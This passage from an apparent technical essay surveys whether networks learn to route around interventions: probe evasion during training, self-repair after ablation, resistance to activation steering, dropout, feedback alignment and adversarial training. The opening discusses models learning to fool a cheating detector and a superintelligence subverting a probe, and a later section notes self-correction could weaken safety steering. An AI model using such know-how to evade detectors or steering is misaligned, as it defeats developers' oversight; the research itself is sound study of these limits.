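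The two sides also disagree about what happens as training continues. On the easiest-route view, the pressure to evade the detector should fade, because a model that has stopped cheating gives it little to penalise. Mowshowitz expects the pressure to last as long as cheating would be rewarded. The outcome therefore depends largely on how often real tasks reward cheating more than honest work, and on how likely a model is to stumble on a form of cheating that the detector misses. A more capable model might not have to find one by chance, and *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes that its argument probably fails against a superintelligence that deliberately works out how to subvert the probe.

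The easiest-route view also risks explaining every result after the fact, since whatever a network learned can be called the easiest solution. To predict a result, researchers would have to measure ease beforehand. They could count how many training steps a network needs to learn the honest solution on its own, and how many it needs to learn to fool the detector when rewarded only for that.

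## Whether repair after ablation is learned compensation

Both sides of this dispute expect networks to find ways around some interventions, and people often cite ablation experiments as proof that they do. In these experiments, researchers wait until a language model has finished training, then delete a part that seems to contribute most to its performance on a task. The model still performs the task because later parts contribute differently. Gradient descent never updates the damaged model's weights, so the model cannot have learned to compensate for that particular deletion. Either training had already produced a general ability to cope with lost parts, or this self-repair is a side effect of something else.

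### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wanted to know how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.) The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which the team named name movers, were mainly responsible for the last step, attending to "Mary" and raising its logit.

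They then replaced each of the three heads' outputs with its average over similar sentences about other people, which keeps the grammar but removes the name. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now raised the logit of the right name, and the team called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four of these had closely resembled name movers before the ablation, while the others had attended to both names or to the wrong one. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause, since it trains a network to work with parts missing.

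McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer can also break later ones.

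The reason was that later layers changed their contributions. When the team ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later response was also close to proportional to the ablated layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the two accounted for 92% of the variance.

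McGrath and colleagues found this repair puzzling because it seems to waste parameters protecting the model against damage it never encounters in use. They suggested that gradient descent might occasionally break a component by accident, which would make backup components useful during training. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was only a conjecture.

### Repair by losing an opponent

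Some of the repair in the DeepMind model came from late multilayer perceptrons that lowered the logit of the model's top answer. When the team ablated an attention layer that promoted the answer, these perceptrons lowered the logit less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the effect with a simple case in which one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response, so the net contribution is $0.3x$. If researchers delete the first component, the subtraction disappears too, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Anyone who expected a fall of $x$ would conclude that the network had repaired 70% of the damage, although no component had replaced the deleted one.

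McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such opposing head in detail, head 10.7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Wang's team had noticed that it consistently lowered the logit of the right name. McDougall's team found that it does this to copied words in general. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the team removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained.

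In the sentences about Mary and John, deleting the name movers leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress. Head 10.7 and a similar head in layer 11 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads instead raise the logits of names they attend to. They attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, so deleting the name movers makes them attend to it more. McDougall and colleagues could not identify the signal that controls this attention. Removing only the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the name, barely affected most backup heads.

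These results came from narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single heads in several model families, on up to a million tokens per model. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token and deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. On some tokens the model did better without the head. For some heads, the size of the contribution hardly predicted the effect of deleting the head.

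Part of the repair did not involve any later head or perceptron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that measures the stream's size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If nothing follows the head except this step, and its replacement contributes nothing to the correct token, the logit changes by

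$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

where $z$ is the original logit, $D$ is the head's contribution, and $S'$ is the size after the deletion. Take a logit of 15, a contribution of 0.5 and a stream that shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which counts as a repair of 0.29. On average across many layers, this step made up for around 30% of a deleted head's contribution, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication.

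The two researchers also found opposing neurons like the perceptrons in the DeepMind model. In Llama-7B, whose final layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one deleted head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Which neuron did this varied from text to text. The researchers had first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. They came to suspect that many cases were by-products of other mechanisms, and doubted that one explanation would cover them all.

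Their most general suggestion was that the running sum is a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it. If the name movers are missing, the draft still lacks the name when it reaches later heads, so those heads can reduce the error by moving it. Two findings support this: backup heads moved names when the researchers gave them the input that name movers normally read, and they also did so in some ordinary text with nothing deleted. But heads that continue repeated sequences did not seem to have backups. Where the suggestion holds, backup heads are doing something they also do in an undamaged network, and training need not have prepared them for damage.

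### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs proposed a single rule for much of this behaviour. They point out that deleting a component gives only two states to compare, before and after, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

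They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and asked each whether short statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m = (a+a')/2$ and the contrast $\Delta = a'-a$, they set the neuron to

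$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's activation. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is unchanged. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading. At $\lambda = -1$ it is the value for the partner statement, so it supports the wrong verdict.

Any ablation sets the neuron to some value $v$, which corresponds to a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing the activation with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0 for both statements. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $-2$ on the true statement, which goes well past the partner's activation. The same ablation gives a dose of $+2$ on the false statement, which doubles the signal for the right verdict. Researchers who ablate by setting activations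 to zero may therefore unknowingly apply quite different interventions to different inputs.

At each dose, the team measured the contribution $E$ of a later component, which could be a neuron or a direction that an attention head writes to. They gave it the activation it would have had on the partner statement under the same treatment, then recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive $E$ means that the component supports the verdict, and a negative $E$ means that it opposes it. Within the natural range, from $\lambda = -1$ to $\lambda = 1$, the measurements lay close to a straight line:

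$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. The team calls a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, because it contributes more to the verdict as the core's support weakens. A component with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

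Take a counterweight with own $= 1$ and $\gamma = -2$:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | Untouched | $1 - 2 = -1$ |
| $\lambda = 0$ | No signal | $1 - 0 = +1$ |
| $\lambda = -1$ | Signal for the wrong verdict | $1 + 2 = +3$ |

The same two constants produce all three values, so nothing has switched on. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would see opposition change to support and might well report that a backup had switched on.

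When real counterweights appear to repair the verdict within the natural range, they are often just opposing it less. One neuron in Mistral's last layer, with fitted values of about $-0.39$ for own and $-0.40$ for $\gamma$, opposes the verdict by about 0.79 in the untouched model, by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and hardly at all when the core supports the wrong verdict. Ahmad and colleagues saw the contributions of 53 components change sign at some dose, but 32 of these changed only beyond $\lambda = -1$, outside the natural range.

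The core could influence 81 of the directions the team had selected, and 68 of these followed the law with a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, then tested them at $\frac{1}{2}$ and $-\frac{1}{2}$. The $R^2$ of the predictions ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across models (1 would be perfect).

They also returned to GPT-2 Small and treated two of the name movers as the core. Of the ten later heads in the circuit, seven followed the law, all as counterweights, including five that Wang's team had labelled backups. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had by far the steepest slope, at $-0.89$. The similar head in layer 11 had a curved response at first. It responded to the name movers largely through head 10.7, and its response became a straight line when the team included head 10.7 in the intervention.

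This description covers both copy suppression heads, which respond by suppressing a name less, and backup heads, which respond by promoting it more. The law gives the size of a component's response, but not how the component produces it.

### How much the law explains

In the components the team tested, the response usually grew steadily as the intervention got stronger. This is hard to explain if backups stay inactive until something breaks, and the evidence is strongest against that idea. It is less clear how much self-repair in general works this way.

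The four larger models performed only one task, and the team read the verdict from a single token. GPT-2 Small added a second task but only ten heads. The team also selected directions whose outputs were easy to interpret because they raised or lowered the logits of words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". They made this selection from the weights alone, before trying any dose, so they could not have picked components for behaving well. But the 52 to 16 split describes a selected group and may not hold for a typical sample of components.

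The count of 68 also depends on whether the slope differs from zero, which is a weaker requirement than a good fit. In a simpler version of the fit, with the same *own* for true and false statements, the line explained less than a fifth of the variation for seven of the 68. The test doses lay between the doses used for fitting, so the results show that the response is smooth, but another gentle curve might have predicted them equally well. The line fails outside the natural range. At $\lambda = -7$, it predicts a contribution of 2.4 for the Mistral neuron, but the measured values were 1.4 and 1.7.

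Ahmad and colleagues audited three neurons and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution when they swapped the core's activation for another. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% is for deletions. A swap need not shrink the residual stream as a deletion does, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters for deletions.

### Activations outside the natural range

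The law does not apply to many ordinary ablations. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the two name-mover heads with their averages, the typical dose was close to 0, as intended. But the dose was outside the natural range in 8% of sentence pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

Other interventions have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that three other common ways of altering activations produced activations measurably different from natural ones: adding an average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs.

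Such differences can be harmless. If later layers do not use a direction, an intervention can move the activations any distance along it without changing the output. An unusual combination of values can also be harmless. Suppose two quantities normally rise and fall together, and an intervention pairs a high value of one with a low value of the other. If later layers use only the sign of the second quantity, and its sign has not changed, the output stays the same.

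Altered activations are dangerous when they trigger a pathway that natural inputs never use. The output may even match the researchers' prediction, so they take it as confirmation of how the model normally works. Researchers can make this mistake with self-repair, because a head that restores the answer after an ablation may be responding to a pattern that no text could have produced. In that case, its response is weak evidence about the intact model. Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid setting activations to zero and to hold the normalisation fixed while they ablate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes training the intervention to keep activations near natural ones along the directions that affect behaviour. So far this has improved results on synthetic tasks.

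### Where the opposition comes from

The slope $\gamma$ describes a finished network. It leaves open why training produced components that oppose one another, and the opposition may itself be a kind of learned compensation. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression corrects earlier heads that copy too eagerly. Suppose that these heads give a repeated word a probability $p$, although it is the correct next word in only a fraction $q$ of such cases. The average loss is

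$$L = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and its rate of change with the word's logit is $p-q$. If $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$, training pushes the logit down. Gradient descent can weaken the heads that copy, or it can strengthen a later head that subtracts from their prediction. If copying is useful elsewhere, the second change may cost less.

A counterweight would be compensating for another part of the network, which is present throughout training, rather than for the ablation. When a network absorbs a fixed vector, its correction remains after the vector is removed. A counterweight's opposition instead shrinks with the signal it opposes, which is why part of the behaviour survives.

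Some evidence supports this account. GPT-2 Small was slightly overconfident in its predictions, and removing head 10.7's direct effect on the output made it underconfident on balance. McDougall and colleagues warn that this could be incidental. They also considered whether such heads form because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, which would tend to make it repeat the current word. But copy suppression also appears, though more weakly, in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Unlike GPT-2, those models were also trained without dropout, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

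The best evidence so far on when the opposition forms comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues ran the same interventions on the base version of each of their four models. The main counterweights responded in the same way, so the opposition dates from pretraining. Instruction tuning strengthened it in places. Two Llama neurons that clearly opposed the verdict in the tuned model had only weak effects in the base version.

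A more precise answer would require copies of a model saved during pretraining. McDougall's team proposed using them to check whether suppressing heads appear at the same time as copying heads, but left the test for later work. If suppression developed only after copying did, that would suggest it formed as a correction. If both appeared together, it would be harder to say that one formed in response to the other. To find out whether networks learn to compensate for ablation itself, researchers would have to keep a component deleted while training continued and see whether the slopes of later components changed. None of these self-repair studies did so.

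Existing repair would nevertheless make compensation easier to learn in such training. With the name movers gone, GPT-2 Small keeps 95% of its logit difference on the sentences about Mary and John. Gradient descent would have little left to recover on those sentences, and the heads that could recover it already compensate for most of the deletion. By the measure of ease proposed for the easiest-route view, a network should need few training steps to compensate for this deletion, and more if it has no such heads.

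### Resistance to steering within a response

A network with fixed weights can also recover during a response, because its earlier output becomes part of its input. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while a steering vector pushed them toward something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the vector promoted body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the vector was still active.

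This model restarted in 7.4% of responses and gave a better answer afterwards in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The measure counts only explicit corrections, so it would miss a return to the subject without one.

The model can restart its response without detecting steering, because reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction. When the team gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In a matched test, the steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded, so steering makes correction harder.

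The model's improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The team scored how well the steered model stayed on the subject. It scored 8.7 when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected text, and 54.5 on the text it wrote after its own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the particular wording of the correction, from internal mechanisms it activates, or from both. The team found 26 sparse-autoencoder features that play some part in restarts. Setting them to zero cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features produced no such fall.

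Instructions changed the behaviour far more. When the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic, the model restarted in 31.7% of responses. Restarting could make models harder to manipulate through their activations, but it could also weaken steering that developers use for safety.

McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. No steering vector was active during the fine-tuning, so the model was not directly trained to overcome one. They list training under active steering as the next experiment.

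## Dropout and other disturbances: why random and fixed ones teach different things

In the self-repair experiments, researchers damaged networks after training. If they disturb a network during training instead, gradient descent can adapt the weights to the disturbance, and the result depends heavily on whether the disturbance stays the same from one step to the next. Dropout changes at every step, whereas a faulty analogue chip distorts the same calculations in the same way at every step. A network trained on such a chip can come to depend on its faults.

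### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, which they blamed partly on co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several other specific units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, explain how this arises. Gradient descent changes each weight given what every other unit is doing, so some units end up correcting the mistakes of others. An arrangement that needs many units to work together can fit the training data very well, but it is more likely to fail on new data than several smaller arrangements.

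Dropout makes such arrangements unreliable. For each training example, the program does the following:

1. It keeps each unit with probability $p$, usually 0.5 for units in the middle layers, and sets the outputs of the rest to zero.
2. It runs the example through the thinned network that remains and computes the loss.
3. It backpropagates through the same thinned network, so the deleted units learn nothing from this example.
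4. It draws a new random selection for the next example.

After training, every unit stays on. More units are then active than during training, so the program multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by $p$.

On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. Srivastava and colleagues looked for dropout's effect on co-adaptation by training two networks to reconstruct images of digits, one with dropout and one without. The networks did about equally well on new images, but individual units seemed to detect meaningful features, such as edges, strokes and spots, only in the network trained with dropout. This evidence is suggestive, since it comes from looking at pictures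 of the weights rather than measuring how much the units relied on one another.

### A fixed deletion and a random one

A network with two weights is enough to show why randomness matters. Suppose both inputs always equal 1, the network outputs $w_1 + w_2$, and the right answer is 1. The loss is the squared error.

Suppose first that researchers delete the second input at every step. The output is then $w_1$ and the loss is $(1-w_1)^2$, so gradient descent compensates for the deletion by moving $w_1$ to 1, which brings the loss to 0. The second weight doesn't affect the output, so it never changes. If $w_2$ started at 0, the output stays at 1 when the second input returns. If both weights were $\frac12$ before the deletion, the output rises to 1.5. This overshoot is the opposite of the error the deletion first caused, and it marks an absorbed intervention.

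Now let them delete each input independently half of the time, without rescaling. The four combinations are equally likely, and the squared errors for two choices of weights are:

| Inputs present | Both weights $\frac23$ | Weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $\frac19$ | 0 |
| First only | $\frac19$ | 0 |
| Second only | $\frac19$ | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Average | $\frac13$ | $\frac12$ |

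The solution that was perfect under the fixed deletion now has an average loss of $\frac12$, and no other pair of weights does better than $\frac23$ each. The expected loss shows why:

$$\left(1-\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right)^2+\frac{w_1^2+w_2^2}{4}$$

The first term depends on the average effect of the deletions, which is to halve the output. Training partly compensates by making the weights add up to $\frac43$ instead of 1, so the output is too high by $\frac13$ when both inputs are present. The weights thus adjust to the predictable part of a random disturbance, and the rescaling after training in ordinary dropout corrects for this adjustment.

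The second term comes from the unpredictable part, which no setting of the weights can cancel. For a given sum of the weights, this term is smallest when the weights are equal, so the network spreads its reliance over both inputs. Spreading reduces the loss more when there are more inputs. With $n$ identical inputs, the best weights are $2/(n+1)$ each and the expected loss is $1/(n+1)$. With nine inputs the loss is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a network that relied on only one of them.

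Srivastava and colleagues give the general result for linear regression. If $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in example $i$, $X$ is the table of these values and $y$ holds the right answers, training with dropout minimises on average

$$\lVert y-pXw\rVert^2+p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2\sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

This is ordinary regression plus a penalty on large weights, scaled by the size of each weight's feature. Doubling a feature's values quadruples the penalty on a weight of the same size, and a feature that is usually zero incurs little penalty. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) reports a related effect in logistic regression, a simple classification method, where dropout favours rare but useful features. Deep networks have no comparably simple formula, so evidence about them has to come from experiments.

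### Skipping layers at random

Dropout has largely disappeared from the training of large language models. Developers usually go through an enormous body of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) argues for bringing back a version that skips whole layers. This version saves computation during training, and the finished model still works when someone removes layers to make it faster.

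They carried out more than 2,400 training runs. In their recommended recipe, the first layer is always present and the chance of skipping a layer rises steadily with depth. The chances also fall over the course of training and reach zero at the end. For a model with 3.9 billion parameters, the last layer started with an 80% chance of being skipped. The team compared this model with one trained without skipping:

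| Layers used after training | Loss without layer dropout | Loss with layer dropout |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.732 | 1.745 |
| Every other layer | 6.446 | 2.129 |
| The first three quarters | 3.834 | 2.143 |

A loss of 6.446 corresponds to a perplexity of about 630, which means the model does as well as if it were guessing among 630 equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.129 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8. With half its layers removed, the model trained with layer dropout predicted text about as well as an intact ordinary model with 503 million parameters, which had a loss of 2.110. Layer dropout made the full model only slightly worse, and in a pair of models with 1.8 billion parameters, the one trained with layer dropout was slightly better even with all its layers.

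The tolerance was partly specific to the kind of damage seen in training. Elhoushi and colleagues trained some smaller models in which only every other layer could be skipped. These models tolerated the loss of scattered layers best, but they showed no improvement when the final layers were missing. Random disturbances seem to teach a network to withstand the kinds of damage sampled during training, and less reliably other kinds.

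Models also kept this tolerance when their dropout rate was gradually reduced to zero during training. They did about as well without their final layers as models trained with a constant rate, when both had saved the same amount of computation. But the rate reached zero only at the end of training, so it is unclear how long the tolerance would last if training continued without dropout.

Ordinary training already gives networks some tolerance of removed components, as the self-repair experiments suggested. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed layers from Llama-2-7B one at a time, and for 21 of the 31 layers tested, perplexity rose by less than 0.5. But when the same study removed four random layers at once from a Mistral model, perplexity ranged from 8.7 to 134.7 across three draws. The clearest benefit of layer dropout is therefore that it helps networks tolerate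 losing many layers at once.

### Training with a faulty chip in the loop

Analogue chips represent a network's numbers as physical quantities such as voltages or light intensities, which can save time and energy. Small variations in manufacturing make each component slightly inaccurate, and *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) describes these errors as fixed distortions. Since the errors differ from chip to chip, a network trained in software often performs poorly on real hardware. One remedy is hardware-in-the-loop training, in which the chip computes the outputs while a computer calculates the weight updates.

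Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, tried this on BrainScaleS, an analogue system built at Heidelberg University that imitates the electrical pulses of neurons. They trained a small network to distinguish five handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 97% in software and fell to 72% when they transferred it to the hardware. Further training with the hardware in the loop raised it to 95%. The weights needed only slight adjustments, which were computed using a simplified software model that did not include the errors of individual components.

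The recovery alone does not show whether the network had learned to cope with errors in general or only with those of that particular hardware. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, tested this on a later BrainScaleS chip, whose 32 artificial neurons learned to move the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong. After training, the chip aimed the paddle well enough to catch the ball from 85% of the ball's possible positions. The team then kept the learned weights but randomly changed which physical neuron handled which paddle position. The score fell to 47%, then recovered to 81% after 50,000 more rounds of learning.

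Manufacturing differences make some neurons on the chip fire more easily than others, and learning gave these neurons lower weights for the moves that earned no reward. Across the chip, the weights for unrewarded moves had a correlation of 0.76 with the input strength a neuron needed to fire. The learning rule strengthened or weakened connections according to reward and did not use gradient descent, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about backpropagation, but it suggests that fitting a fixed disturbance is not limited to one training method.

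The same chip also produced noise that varied randomly from moment to moment. Learning could not cancel this noise but benefited from it, because the noise varied the paddle's movements and so revealed which ones earned a reward. A software simulation without noise never did better than chance, but adding noise allowed it to learn.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, measured the cost of moving a network between devices. They simulated optical chips that classified handwritten digits and gave each chip its own random manufacturing errors:

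| Training method | Accuracy on the faulty chip used for training | Accuracy on chips with other errors |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop, with a learned model of the chip's errors | 92.3% | 58.6% |
| In the loop, with sharpness-aware training | 96.1% | 95.2% |

A network trained in software for a perfect chip scored 69.1% on a faulty one. The network in the first row had therefore adapted so closely to one set of errors that it did worse on other chips than a network trained without any. The in-loop method also needed a good estimate of the gradient. When Xu and colleagues computed the updates as if the chip were perfect, accuracy reached only 67.7%, so the rough updates that worked for Schmitt's small network are not always enough.

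Sharpness-aware training adds a second disturbance. At each step, the program finds the small change to the chip's settings that would raise the loss most, and computes the update with that change in place. This disturbance is worst-case rather than random, but it also changes as the network learns. It leads training toward settings where small errors of any kind have little effect on the loss. The chip's own errors stayed the same at every step, but the network no longer depended on them.

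A carefully chosen fixed disturbance can also produce weights that work elsewhere. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022) proposes training on a software model of a very faulty optical chip. Less faulty chips can compute every function that this chip can, and more, so what the network learns within its limits transfers to them without retraining.

### Adapting to the wrong gradient

Networks can also adapt to a fixed disturbance of the gradient. Backpropagation sends the output error $e$ backward through the same weights that carry signals forward. If $W$ contains the weights from a hidden layer to the output, the hidden layer receives $W^\top e$. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain could keep such exact copies of its forward connections. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced $W^\top$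 with a fixed random matrix $B$, so the hidden layer received $Be$. They called the method feedback alignment.

The hidden layer still learned something useful from this random signal. On handwritten digits, the network had an average error of 2.1% over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. At the start of a simpler task, the random signal was at about 90 degrees to the correct one and carried no useful information. The angle soon shrank, although it never reached zero. Since $B$ was fixed, the forward weights must have adapted to it.

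A network with one hidden unit shows how. Let the input be 1, the hidden unit $h = u$, the output $wh$, and the target 1. Feedback alignment changes $u$ in proportion to $be$ and $w$ in proportion to $eh$, where $b$ is the fixed feedback weight and $e$ is the target minus the output. Suppose $b = -1$ and both weights start at 0. The error is positive, so the first update makes $u$, and therefore $h$, negative, and the next makes $w$ negative too. Now that $w$ has the same sign as $b$, the feedback pushes $u$ in the direction that reduces the error. With small steps, training ends at about $u = -1.26$ and $w = -0.79$, whose product is 1. With $b = +1$, both weights would have been positive and the output would have been the same.

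In larger networks, too, information about the feedback passes into the hidden layer's weights and from there into the output weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed this by training the layers in turns. The hidden layer began to learn effectively only after the output weights had adjusted.

Unlike changing a chip, changing the feedback after training would not affect the network's accuracy until training resumed, because the feedback plays no part in producing the output. In the small example, suppose researchers switch $b$ to $+1$ and raise the target to 1.2. The error is positive, so $u$ increases, but because $w$ is negative, this lowers the output and increases the error. The updates to $w$ are still correct and, in this case, large enough to outweigh the harm.

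Lillicrap and colleagues successfully used feedback alignment to train networks with several hidden layers, but *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) reports that the method fails to reach good accuracy in deeper networks and performs less well with little data. In its test of a five-layer network, the random signals did not line up with the true gradients.

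Even so, the result is a warning to developers who edit gradients to stop a network from learning something. An edit that distorts the error signal in the same way at every step may only slow the learning, because the forward weights can change until the distorted signal is useful. Deleting part of the signal is a stronger measure than scrambling it, but it also failed in Goodfire's pirate example.

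## Adversarial training: when a network beats only the attack it was trained on

In adversarial training, researchers recompute the perturbation from the network's current weights at every step, so it changes as the network learns, unlike the errors of a faulty chip. The network may learn to give the right answer despite the perturbation, or its weights may change so that the same computation produces a weaker perturbation.

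Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which often fail when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $\delta$ is the change to the image's pixels, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images.

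Finding the true maximum is too expensive for a large network, so researchers approximate it. A single-step attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

A single-step attack works well if the loss is nearly linear over the permitted range. A multi-step attack takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit. It can follow a curved loss, but each extra step adds a backpropagation pass.

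### Catastrophic overfitting

An early sign of trouble with single-step attacks came in 2016, when *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reported that some networks trained on them classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack uses the true label to compute its changes to the image, so those changes can reveal the label. The effect vanished with attacks that did not use the true label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a similar idea and compares the attack's pattern to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network has learned to respond to.

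Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the failure its name, catastrophic overfitting. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then tested the networks with a 50-step attack:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under the 50-step attack | Training time |
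|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step of size 10 from a random starting point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of size 16 from a random starting point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked one collapse during training. At about the 23rd pass through the training images, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The single-step attack abruptly stopped being a good approximation of the multi-step attack, which until then had never raised the average loss more than 5% above the level the single step reached.

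This happened because the loss had become sharply curved around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curvature by comparing the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 if the loss is linear, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

An image with a single pixel shows why curvature defeats the attack. Let $\varepsilon=1$, and compare two networks whose losses depend on the change $\delta$ as follows:

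$$L_{\text{flat}}(\delta)=1+0.2\,\delta\qquad\qquad L_{\text{bent}}(\delta)=1+\sin(\pi\delta)$$

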